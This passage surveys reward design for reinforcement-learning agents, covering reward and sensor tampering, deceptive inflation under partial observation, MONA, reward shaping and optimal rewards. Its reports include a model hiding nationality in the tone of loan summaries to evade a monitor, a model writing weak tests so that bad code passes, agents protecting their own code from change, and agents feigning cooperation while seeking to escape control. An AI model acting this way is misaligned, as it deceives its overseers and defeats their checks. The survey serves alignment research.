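The paper also covers an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. It can get full reward from the delusion box as long as its code is unchanged, so modification is the only threat to its reward. A deluded agent may therefore act to protect itself rather than remain passive.

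### Scoring histories

One response is to stop treating reward as an external signal. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement learning produces agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which doesn't match human goals. He proposed agents that apply a utility function to their whole history of interaction. Changing a number on a reward channel doesn't increase such an agent's utility unless its utility function assigns value to that number.

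Applying a function to the agent's history isn't enough by itself. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent does this, but its function uses only the observations, so it gives a faked sequence the same score as a real one. A function that also uses the actions can score them differently, because only the faked history contains the program for the box. The designer still has to write a function that scores both correctly, which is the same problem the assessor had with the sensor command.

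Dewey's agents can also learn which utility function to use. They start with a pool of candidates and assign each a probability given the evidence so far. Suppose the car thinks there is a 70% chance that the passenger dislikes the slow lane by 5 units and a 30% chance that they dislike it by 25. It would then use the expected penalty of 11 units. The right function has to be in the pool, and the designer has to specify how evidence affects each candidate's probability.

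That second requirement is difficult to meet. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent learning the intended reward from a user's feedback never observes that reward, so it can't learn from experience how the feedback relates to it. The designer has to specify that relationship. If the designer assumes that feedback always comes from a user acting sensibly, the agent may misread feedback it has corrupted. Even when the designer's assumptions are right, the agent has a reason to seek more informative feedback, and might forcefully interrogate the user to get it.

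### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a different remedy. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then calculates utility from the state of that model. Let h be the history and z a possible course of events inside the model. The utility of the history is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) × u(h, z),

summed over all values of z. For the lane car, z would include the actual gap, whatever the sensor reads. A car that knows covering blinds the sensor would still believe that 20% of gaps are short, and would value covering and staying at −4.4.

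In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the environment has three true-or-false variables, two of which the agent can see. The variables follow a fixed pattern, but at each step there is a 1% chance of a disturbance. The agent scores 1 whenever its action matches the hidden variable, which it has to infer from the visible ones. It can also overwrite what it sees, but it does better if it doesn't. After overwriting, it would have to rely on its last unaltered observations, and the chance that no disturbance has happened since then falls to about 90% after ten steps and 37% after a hundred.

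In the other example, the agent can directly see a variable that stays the same for four steps and is then redrawn at random. An agent that keeps watching can predict the variable perfectly on three steps out of four and guess on the fourth, so its score averages 0.875. An agent that overwrites its observations averages 0.5.

In both cases, the agent has an incentive to keep its observations accurate because they help it choose actions. This incentive disappears in a deterministic environment, because an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe. Hibbard notes this exception and says that his argument rests on examples rather than a proof covering a broad class of agents.

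The remedy also requires the designer to know something about the environment in advance. The designer writes the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function has to describe what to look for in that model. In the first example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", which would fail if the learned model contained no such variable, or several. Hibbard's more realistic example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model.

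The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler failures, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is true, but it seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, because a maximiser is drawn to any error that makes an action look better than it is. Suppose the car notices that it never reads "short" after covering its sensor, and concludes that covering makes gaps longer. It would then cover the sensor for the passenger's sake. To correct the mistake, it would have to uncover the sensor at different times and notice that it sometimes reads "short" immediately. Hibbard's agents learn in roughly this way, during a training period before they start acting on the utility function.

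### What each remedy requires

Everitt and colleagues bring these proposals into one framework. They separate tampering with the reward function, as when a car rewrites its table of rewards, from tampering with the function's input, as when a car covers its sensor. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving.

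A robot that turns its head changes its observations without tampering with them. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat the relationship between the observation and the features that matter for the task as a separate variable with an intended range. The agent tampers when it pushes that relationship outside the range. In a causal diagram, a path from the action through this variable to the observation and then to the reward means the agent may have an incentive to tamper. If there is no such path, the diagram rules out that incentive.

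The incentive to tamper with observations can be weaker if the agent and the reward function use the same ones, because the agent needs good information to act well. If they have separate instruments, the agent can corrupt the reward function's observations while keeping its own accurate. A designer who uses an extra camera to watch the fishbowl should therefore make sure the car can't affect the camera.

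Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and it can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a lens. If the reward counts visible diamonds in the goal area, the agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and walking there.

A reward based on the whole history can solve this. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, the designer can reward the agent only as long as it has followed that policy. In the grid, this means one step up, one step right, and then stopping. As Everitt and colleagues admit, this is rarely practical, because a designer who knows the right policy could simply program it. A useful reward would have to be given for success however the agent achieved it, and success is harder to detect when the agent can influence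 the evidence.

Basing rewards on the agent's beliefs, which is how Hibbard's proposal has been described, requires more assumptions. The reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly, and the beliefs have to represent progress on the task, which they will do only if observations sometimes reveal it. The agent also has to keep encoding its beliefs in the same way. One version of a model might store 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and a retrained version as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first encoding would then encourage the opposite behaviour in the retrained version.

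An agent that plans for changes to its model may try to prevent them, even when retraining would improve it. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent has no incentive to do this if it chooses each action as though its current model will control all its later actions. Their result assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

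| Remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Utility over the history, including actions | A rule that scores tampering histories correctly |
| Learned utility over the history | The right candidate in the pool, and a correct link from evidence to utility |
| Utility over a learned model | An accurate model, and a description that picks out the right part of it |
| Reward on the agent's beliefs | Beliefs that track the task, and a reward function that reads them correctly |

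None of these stops an agent from replacing the reward function, because the original function's penalties no longer apply once it is replaced. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues recommend having the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function. Hibbard proves that an agent that does this won't replace its utility function, assuming among other things that the agent makes a change only if it is a strict improvement and that nothing outside the agent can read or alter its program.

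Stability is harmful if the current reward function is wrong. In another grid, the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks over diamonds, and the user will correct it if the agent passes by. An agent that considers the correction's effect when planning avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that ignores this effect has no reason to avoid the user, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

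### An evaluator who sees part of what happened

Many AI systems now learn from human feedback. People rate the system's behaviour, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. The people giving the ratings then serve as the sensor. In one early experiment, people watching a video sometimes thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when it hadn't, and rewarded the wrong behaviour.

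Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when the evaluator sees only part of what the agent did. They model the evaluator's belief as a probability distribution over everything that could have happened, given what the evaluator saw. For any policy,

judged value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

Suppose training finds the policy that the evaluator rates highest, but its true value is lower than the best policy's. Then the evaluator must either overestimate this policy more than it does the best one, which Lang, Foote and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which they call overjustification. In overjustification, the agent gives up true value to correct the evaluator's underestimate. Both can happen without the agent intending anything.

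The lane car example can illustrate both. Suppose the evaluator sees the sensor readings and the lane but not the road, so it mistakes an unexplained lane change for a dangerous swerve and scores it −18 instead of −7. The car can explain each lane change aloud, which corrects the mistake but causes the passenger 5 units of annoyance each time.

| Policy | True value | Overestimate | Underestimate | Judged value |
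|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense honestly, say nothing | −1.8 | 0 | 2.2 | −4.0 |
| Sense honestly, explain | −2.8 | 0 | 0 | −2.8 |
| Cover the sensor, stay | −4.4 | 3.9 | 0 | −0.5 |

If the car can cover its sensor, training favours covering it. Blocking this deception still leaves the evaluator's other mistake in place, so training then favours the talkative car, although the passenger would prefer the quiet one.

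Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to correct for such mistakes by modelling what the evaluator believes. If we know that someone praised the robot hand because they thought it had grasped the ball, we can count the praise as being for grasping the ball, not for what the hand actually did.

They think it is unrealistic for people to hold probabilities over whole sequences of events, so they describe beliefs in terms of features. Each sequence contains some amount of each feature. The sequence's true value is the sum of those amounts, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes the feature. The evaluator's rating uses the same weights but applies them to the amounts they believe are present. Those beliefs can be wrong even when the evaluator sees everything, as when someone can't tell whether a mathematical proof is correct.

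For example, suppose an evaluator gives −12 to a trip they believe had a near miss and a minute's delay, and −2 to a trip they believe had only a minute's delay. We can infer that the evaluator deducts 10 points for a near miss and 2 for a minute's delay. If we know that the second trip also had a near miss, which the evaluator didn't notice, we can correct its score to −12.

This fails if the evaluator always believes that near misses and delays come in equal numbers. From their ratings, we can then learn only that one near miss and one delay together lower the score by 12, so we can't score a trip that had one without the other. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs across all observations span, in the linear algebra sense, every combination of features that can really occur.

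The method requires knowing what the evaluator believes, and nobody has a full list of the features people think in. Lang and Forré therefore also prove a weaker result, that a substitute model of the evaluator's beliefs is enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings compatible with the true model and leaves no ambiguity of its own. The substitute can use different features from the evaluator's, as long as a linear translation between the two agrees with the evaluator's beliefs. Their preliminary proposal is to build it from a large pretrained AI model. If the substitute missed one of the evaluator's false beliefs, however, the agent could again exploit that belief.

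Lang and Forré cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which language models benefited from false beliefs of this kind. They misled people with limited time or competence into overrating the models' answers and programs.

### The user's state of mind as part of the reward

*Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the user's mental state part of the reward. Its model is a POMDP in which the hidden state includes the user's trust, expectations and comfort. The agent estimates these from cues such as facial expressions and posture. One component of the reward is for progress on the task and the other is for the user's satisfaction, and the designer has to decide how to trade them off. For instance, after a clumsy movement, a robot might slow down to rebuild trust.

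The agent can influence its own reward by influencing the user. An agent that can improve someone's state of mind can use the same means to manipulate them, a difficulty Tsoi and colleagues call "influential inseparability." They argue that agents affect users' minds anyway, and that designers can limit this influence only if they model it. They suggest limiting how quickly an agent may change a user's trust, but leave such safeguards to future work.

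Their evidence so far is a small preliminary study in which students drove a robot by remote control, with instructions to drive competently or incompetently. Competence ratings from observers who didn't know the instructions correlated with those instructions at about 0.69. This supports the claim that a robot's movements affect what people think of it. The study doesn't test what happens when an agent learns to maximise people's satisfaction, because people drove the robot.

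Whether such influence counts as tampering depends on what the user cares about. Calming a passenger is useful if they value feeling calm for its own sake, but it is like covering the sensor if their calm matters only as a sign that the car is driving safely. Suppose staying in lane with a short gap earns −20, and a soothing message adds 15 to the car's satisfaction reward. The total of −5 is higher than the −7 for changing lanes, so the car learns to stay in its lane and give the message.

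Satisfaction also depends on expectations, as Tsoi and colleagues emphasise. An agent can pleasantly surprise a user by exceeding low expectations, but it could get the same reward by lowering the expectations first. To prevent this, a designer has to decide which changes in the user's mind should count as benefits, and can't decide that from the agent's estimate of the user's satisfaction.

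## What follows from rewarding actions themselves?

An agent's own actions are the hardest part of its history for it to fake, because the designer can log each command as the agent issues it. This makes actions an attractive basis for a reward, and the goldfish driver's reward was based only on its actions.

A designer may reward or penalize an action for three reasons. The action may be bad for the user in itself, as when a lane change uses fuel and makes the ride less comfortable. It may be evidence about an outcome the agent can't sense, such as a spilled fishbowl. Or the reward or penalty may help the agent learn faster without reflecting anything the user values.

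The reason for penalising an action matters when circumstances change. Suppose a lane change causes the passenger 1 unit of discomfort and has a 2% chance of causing a spill, which is as bad as 60 units of discomfort. The correct penalty is 1 + 0.02 × 60 = 2.2. If the carmaker later adds a spill sensor and penalises each detected spill by 60, the penalty for changing lanes should drop to 1. If it stays at 2.2, the spill risk is counted twice and the car changes lanes too rarely. But a penalty meant only as a hint to help the car learn should not affect its choices once it has finished learning.

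### Hints that leave the best policy alone

A reward meant as a hint can become the agent's goal if it is badly designed. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

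*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each step along the row earns −1, and entering the goal earns 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, going straight to the goal earns 106, which is 2 for each of three steps plus 100 for the goal. But one step forward and one step back earns −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this forever. After 107 round trips, it has earned more than it would by going straight to the goal, and each further trip adds 1.

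Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9. With no discounting, a step forward along the row now earns a bonus of 3 and a step back loses 3. A round trip therefore earns −2, just as it did without the hint.

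To see why this works in general, add up the discounted bonuses over three steps:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel, just as the intermediate values did when the reward was a change in utility, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term approaches zero as T grows. The second term is the same whatever the agent does, so the bonuses can't change which policy is best. If the task ends, the designer should give every final state a potential of zero, or the agent may earn a leftover bonus for finishing in the wrong place.

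This argument holds as long as Φ has one value at each moment, so Φ can also be a function of the agent's history. A designer can therefore use Φ for an agent that never observes the state.

Klassen points out that the ideal potential for each state is the highest expected reward the agent can still earn from it. With this potential, the agent only has to look one step ahead. Designers don't usually know this value, but they can often estimate it. In a grid where 80% of attempted moves succeed, for example, one estimate is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A bad estimate may slow learning, but it doesn't change the best policy. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that an agent that starts with the potentials as its initial estimates makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives the bonuses, so the potential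 acts as a first guess that experience can correct.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward not derived from a potential may make the agent choose a worse policy, unless the designer assumes something more about the environment. With such knowledge, the designer can use other bonuses. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a bonus only has to keep every best action best and every worse action worse, and some bonuses that do this are not derived from a potential. But the designer has to know or estimate which actions are best, which is what the agent was supposed to learn.

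### Hints about what to do

Designers often want to recommend an action, such as moving over, instead of a state. They can do this by letting the potential depend on both, as Φ(s,a). *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) describes how to then recover the original best policy. The agent needs this correction because the bonuses now sum to −Φ(s₀,a₀), which depends on its first action.

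Without the correction, the advice can make the agent do the opposite of what the designer recommends. In the earlier lane example, when the gap is short, moving over is worth −7 and staying is worth −20. Suppose the designer recommends moving over by giving it a potential of 20 and staying a potential of 0. The car then learns values of −27 for moving over and −20 for staying, so it stays if it picks the higher one. It has to add the potentials back before choosing, which restores −7 and −20. The advice helps at the start, when both learned values are zero and the extra 20 makes the car try moving over first.

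*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes a method from Harutyunyan and colleagues for using advice that does not come as a potential. The method accepts any bounded bonus from an expert and learns a matching potential as the agent trains. They suggested starting the potential at zero so that the agent has nothing to add back. This seems doubtful, because the potential that remains in the sum is the one at the moment of the decision, which may be far from zero.

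*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have done without the guarantee, relying on simpler bonuses that can change the best policy. The guarantee is also harder to keep in modern systems. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods, many of which revise the hints during training. He finds that it is still unresolved how the speed of revision relates to the stability of learning. Many systems also store old experiences and learn from them again later. If the stored bonuses come from an old potential and the new ones from a revised potential, the intermediate terms in the sum above no longer cancel.

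### Wishes that no single-step reward can express

Some wishes about conduct can't be turned into a reward for each step at all. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, let a designer describe a task in one of three ways:

- a set of acceptable policies
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of sequences of states and actions, such as preferring to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal in under twenty.

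For each way, they found tasks that no Markov reward (one that depends only on the latest step) can express. The passenger who wanted to stay in the car's starting lane had such a task. One of their examples shows why no Markov reward can work. It has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. Suppose a commuter drives out in the morning and back in the evening, each time by the coast road or the motorway, and wants to take each road once a day. Let C₁ and M₁ be the rewards for the coast road and the motorway in the morning, and C₂ and M₂ the rewards in the evening, after any discounting.

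| Plan | Reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Coast, then motorway | C₁ + M₂ | Yes |
| Motorway, then coast | M₁ + C₂ | Yes |
| Coast both ways | C₁ + C₂ | No |
| Motorway both ways | M₁ + M₂ | No |

The rewards for the two acceptable plans add up to C₁ + C₂ + M₁ + M₂, and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable ones. The designer therefore can't choose numbers that make both acceptable plans earn more than both unacceptable ones. If the acceptable plans tie for the highest reward, the unacceptable ones tie with them.

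As with the lanes, memory solves the problem, because the designer can then reward the car in the evening for taking the road it didn't take in the morning. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar two-state example, in which a reward machine can produce a ranking of policies that no Markov reward can. A reward machine is a reward function with a small memory that it updates as events happen. A reward that depends on the full history would also work, but Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are practical to learn from in general.

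Another option is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a list of Markov rewards that characterises it. For the commuter, one reward could count trips on the coast road and another could count trips on the motorway, with at least one of each required per day. Most learning algorithms maximise a single number, so the agent would need one that can meet several requirements.

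To estimate how common these inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Such sets became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another, although Abel and colleagues warn that such trends may depend on the environment.

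They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, it compares each one with the policies that differ from it by a single action, and looks for rewards that give the acceptable policies higher scores. The algorithm needs a full model of the environment, which a carmaker doesn't have. Lacking one can be a serious problem, because a task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both.

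Even with memory, a reward can't capture everything a designer might want. In another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, the designer cares what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state always produce the same history, so no reward can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues define preferences over outcomes, so their framework doesn't allow a strict preference between the two. But a designer may reasonably care what a car would do if a child ran onto the motorway, even if this never happens in training. To reward the right response, the designer would have to include the situation in training.

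Randomness is also hard to reward. Suppose two cars arrive at a junction together, and the user wants their car to toss a coin to decide whether to go first. The expected reward of tossing a coin is the average of the rewards for going first and for waiting, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. Even a reward that depends on the full history can't make the coin toss the only best choice, unless the history records the toss.

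### Rewarding what an overseer approves

Potential-based hints preserve the best policy under the original reward, even if that policy exploits a flaw in the reward. If a car earns the most reward by covering its sensor, a good potential may only help it learn to cover the sensor sooner.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, instead limit what the agent learns from later rewards. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. With MONA, it gets credit only for

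r(s,a) = r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

When the lane car covers its sensor, ordinary learning credits this action with all the false "long" readings that follow. Under MONA, the action is worth only what the overseer thinks it is worth. An overseer who sees no use for covering the sensor won't approve it, even if they don't recognise it as tampering.

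Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments, using the same rewards for MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning in the two with language models.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write very simple tests that bad programs could pass. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, so the result may not carry over directly to normal training.

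**Reviewing loans.** The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers created synthetic data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten application. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's with suspicion. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its performance.

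In a small grid with two boxes, an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Each box in the hole added 1 to the reward, and each step subtracted 0.01. The agent could block the camera with one box and then get both into the hole, which increased its total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approvals, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but they could still find a planning distance that avoided the trick.

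MONA depends on the overseer not basing approval on real outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to decide by nationality. Asking a prediction market to rate each action could cause the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and bid up a summary the overseer would have rejected.

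The main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. A MONA agent would have struggled to learn it, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance.

We can bound this loss if the overseer is fairly accurate. Suppose the overseer estimates the long-term value of every action to within ε, assuming the agent acts well afterwards. By the same reasoning as before, each choice loses at most 2ε, so 100 choices lose at most 200ε. The bound is useful for short tasks with a good overseer, but not for long tasks where small errors add up.

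MONA also can't prevent tricks that need only one step. In the programming environment, the model could copy the expected answers into its program. A chatbot could flatter a user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate. In January 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for systems at the time, and recommended better monitoring first.

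### Should a reward look only at behaviour?

MONA's reward still depends on what an overseer can see the agent do. Steven Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that this is a flaw in nearly all published reward functions. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. Under such a reward, punishing an agent for lying is the same as punishing it for getting caught. Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught, and eventually to act cooperative while looking for a chance to escape human control.

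Heavier penalties don't fully remove the incentive to lie. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for a lie nobody notices and −20 for one somebody does. Lying then has a positive expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Raising the penalty to 200 lowers that threshold to about 0.5%, but an agent that can choose when to lie will wait until the chance of detection is lower still.

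Byrnes suggests looking at how human social instincts work. People can feel pride or guilt just by thinking about what they have done, even if nobody will ever find out. He uses the fear of spiders to explain how such a reward might work. If the brain gave a negative reward only for seeing a spider, people would learn to close their eyes, so it must also penalize believing that a spider is nearby. An artificial version would need to read the agent's thoughts, at least roughly, and use them in the reward.

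Byrnes admits he doesn't have a complete design. Human instincts also seem a weaker precedent than he suggests, because many people who have them still cheat when they think they can get away with it.

There is a good case for keeping rewards on behaviour. Shapiro and Schachter's result shows that a reward on the full history can, in principle, rank policies correctly. An assessor who knew how often the agent lied undetected could lower the reward for every suspicious history to account for it. Byrnes's objection is strongest when the assessor doesn't know how often this happens, as is normal with a new and capable agent.

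Rewarding thoughts is also risky, because penalising certain thoughts in training may teach the agent to think them in a form the designer can't read. Farquhar and colleagues similarly compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. Their loan experiment is only partial evidence for this. When they accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, the model still hid the nationality in its tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, so the penalty may not have taught it to hide anything. Still, a designer who keeps the agent's thoughts out of the reward can use them as an independent check on its behaviour.

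MONA removes part of the incentive that worries Byrnes, because a lie that would benefit the agent only at a later step earns no reward unless the overseer approves of it when the agent tells it. MONA doesn't help with a lie that convinces the overseer immediately. It also doesn't guarantee honesty, since, as Farquhar and colleagues note, a model may pursue tricks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Byrnes applies his argument to language models only if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning rather than from their earlier training to predict text. If a model gets most of its abilities and habits from text, the reward has less influence, good or bad, on its goals.

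## Should a limited agent be given the user's utility?

If a reward is functionally aligned, the best behaviour for the agent is also the best for the user. But the agent may not find that behaviour. A car that plans only two seconds ahead, forgets where it has been or predicts traffic badly can drive poorly even with a functionally aligned reward. A designer who knows about such a weakness may get better driving from a reward that differs from the user's utility.

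### The optimal reward problem

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) approached this question through evolution. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, yet animals find many other things rewarding, including food, water and exploration. They asked which rewards would make a learning agent most successful by a measure of fitness separate from those rewards.

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, put a designer in the place of evolution. The designer has an objective reward, which scores the agent's behaviour, and the agent gets its own reward, which guides that behaviour. The best reward for the agent is

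R* = arg max E[U(h) | agent G with reward R, in environment M],

where the maximum is over all R in a set of candidates C. Here h is the history the agent produces, and U is the designer's score for that history, usually a sum or average of objective rewards. The designer tries each candidate in the agent and scores the result with U, not with R. When the designer's objective is the user's utility, this is a search for the reward that serves the user best with this particular agent.

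If C includes the objective reward, the best candidate scores at least as high as the objective reward. If the agent optimises perfectly, the two score the same, because the objective reward already leads the agent to the policy with the highest expected U. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) states that solving the problem helps only limited agents. For example, suppose an agent plans three steps ahead and its goal is eight steps away. Under the objective reward, every plan it considers earns nothing, so it picks one at random. A reward that breaks the tie sensibly will improve its score.

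Potential-based hints can break ties too, but they leave the best policy unchanged, and a limited agent may permanently need a different one. In one of Sorg's experiments, an agent on a small grid could eat worms, each worth 0.04 to the designer, or carry a worm to another corner and use it to catch a fish, worth 1. Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward at each length. Fishing took longer to learn, so in short lives the best reward steered the agent towards worms. At 26,000 steps, learning to fish became worthwhile, and the best reward's advantage over the objective reward rose sharply.

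### Hunger and thirst

The best-known example is the hungry-thirsty experiment from Singh and colleagues' 2009 paper. The agent lived on a six-by-six grid with internal walls, food in one corner and water in another. Eating stopped its hunger for one step. After drinking, it had a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again, and it couldn't eat while thirsty. Its fitness went up by one for every step it wasn't hungry, and drinking added nothing directly.

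The agent used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation. It knew its position and whether it was hungry or thirsty, but had to learn where the food and water were. The researchers tested 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each reward gave a number to each combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
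|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

While the agent was hungry, which was most of the time, this reward penalised thirst by 0.04. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst, and fitness was highest with a penalty of 0.04. With larger penalties, the agent could spend more of its life free of thirst but too little of it eating. Singh and colleagues chose the best learning rate and exploration rate for each reward, so poor settings don't explain why the other rewards did worse.

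An agent that received a reward of one when it was not hungry and zero otherwise did very badly, even though this reward matched fitness exactly. The researchers suspected that the agent explored too little. Its value estimates started near zero, so negative rewards would have encouraged exploration by making actions it had tried look worse than ones it hadn't, but this reward was never negative. With unlimited time, Q-learning would converge on the best policy for any of these rewards, so the thirst penalty mainly helped the agent learn within its lifetime.

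### Rewarding what the agent hasn't done lately

Reward terms based on the agent's own history can make up for other limits. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) placed a simulated bird in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm appeared at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The objective was to eat as many worms as possible.

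The researchers added a recency term, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action it took two steps ago earns 0.5, and one it took 20 steps ago earns 0.95. The bird therefore keeps exploring, and more systematically than if it moved at random.

In the first experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The recency term helped at intermediate depths, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning did. It made no difference to a bird that didn't plan at all, because that bird moved at random under any reward, or to one that planned eight or more steps ahead, because that bird was already optimal.

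In later experiments, the birds planned without a depth limit but had other weaknesses. The scores are worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

| Weakness | Random moves | Objective reward | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see distant worms or remember where it has looked | 6.0 | 0.0086 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Can't tell two dark locations apart | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Ignores how the worm's position affects the wind | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

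In the first row, the bird with the objective reward ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than a bird moving at random. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues) explains that the bird got stuck because its model "hallucinated" worms where it had found them before. The best reward gave recency nearly seven times the weight of eating. The reference agent did even better because it kept track of which corridors it had already checked.

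To address the other two weaknesses, the researchers penalised the bird for entering places where its predictions had recently been wrong, and gave it a bonus for actions it had rarely tried so that it would gather enough experience to build a model. With the objective reward, the bird in the second row kept entering and leaving the dark room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other, whereas with the best reward it went around the room. The reward tuned for the dark room also scored 78.2 in the windy world, close to the 80.6 from the reward tuned there.

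That is encouraging for designers who can't test every environment, but the researchers built these small environments to show particular weaknesses. They also tried a standard problem in which an agent swings up a two-link robot arm. A bonus for the height of the arm's tip helped at every setting except the one that represented the arm's position and speed most coarsely.

### Learning the reward as the agent runs

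These searches tested each candidate reward by running the agent repeatedly. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead adjust the reward during a single lifetime. Their algorithm, PGRD (Policy Gradient for Reward Design), uses a reward θ·φ, where φ is a list of features of the agent's observation, action and history, and θ is a list of weights. At each step:

1. The agent uses its current reward and its model to plan d steps ahead, which gives each action a a score Q(a).
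2. It chooses an action at random, with probabilities μ(a) proportional to e^(τQ(a)). A larger τ makes it favour the highest score more strongly.
3. It takes the action and receives the objective reward r and a new observation.
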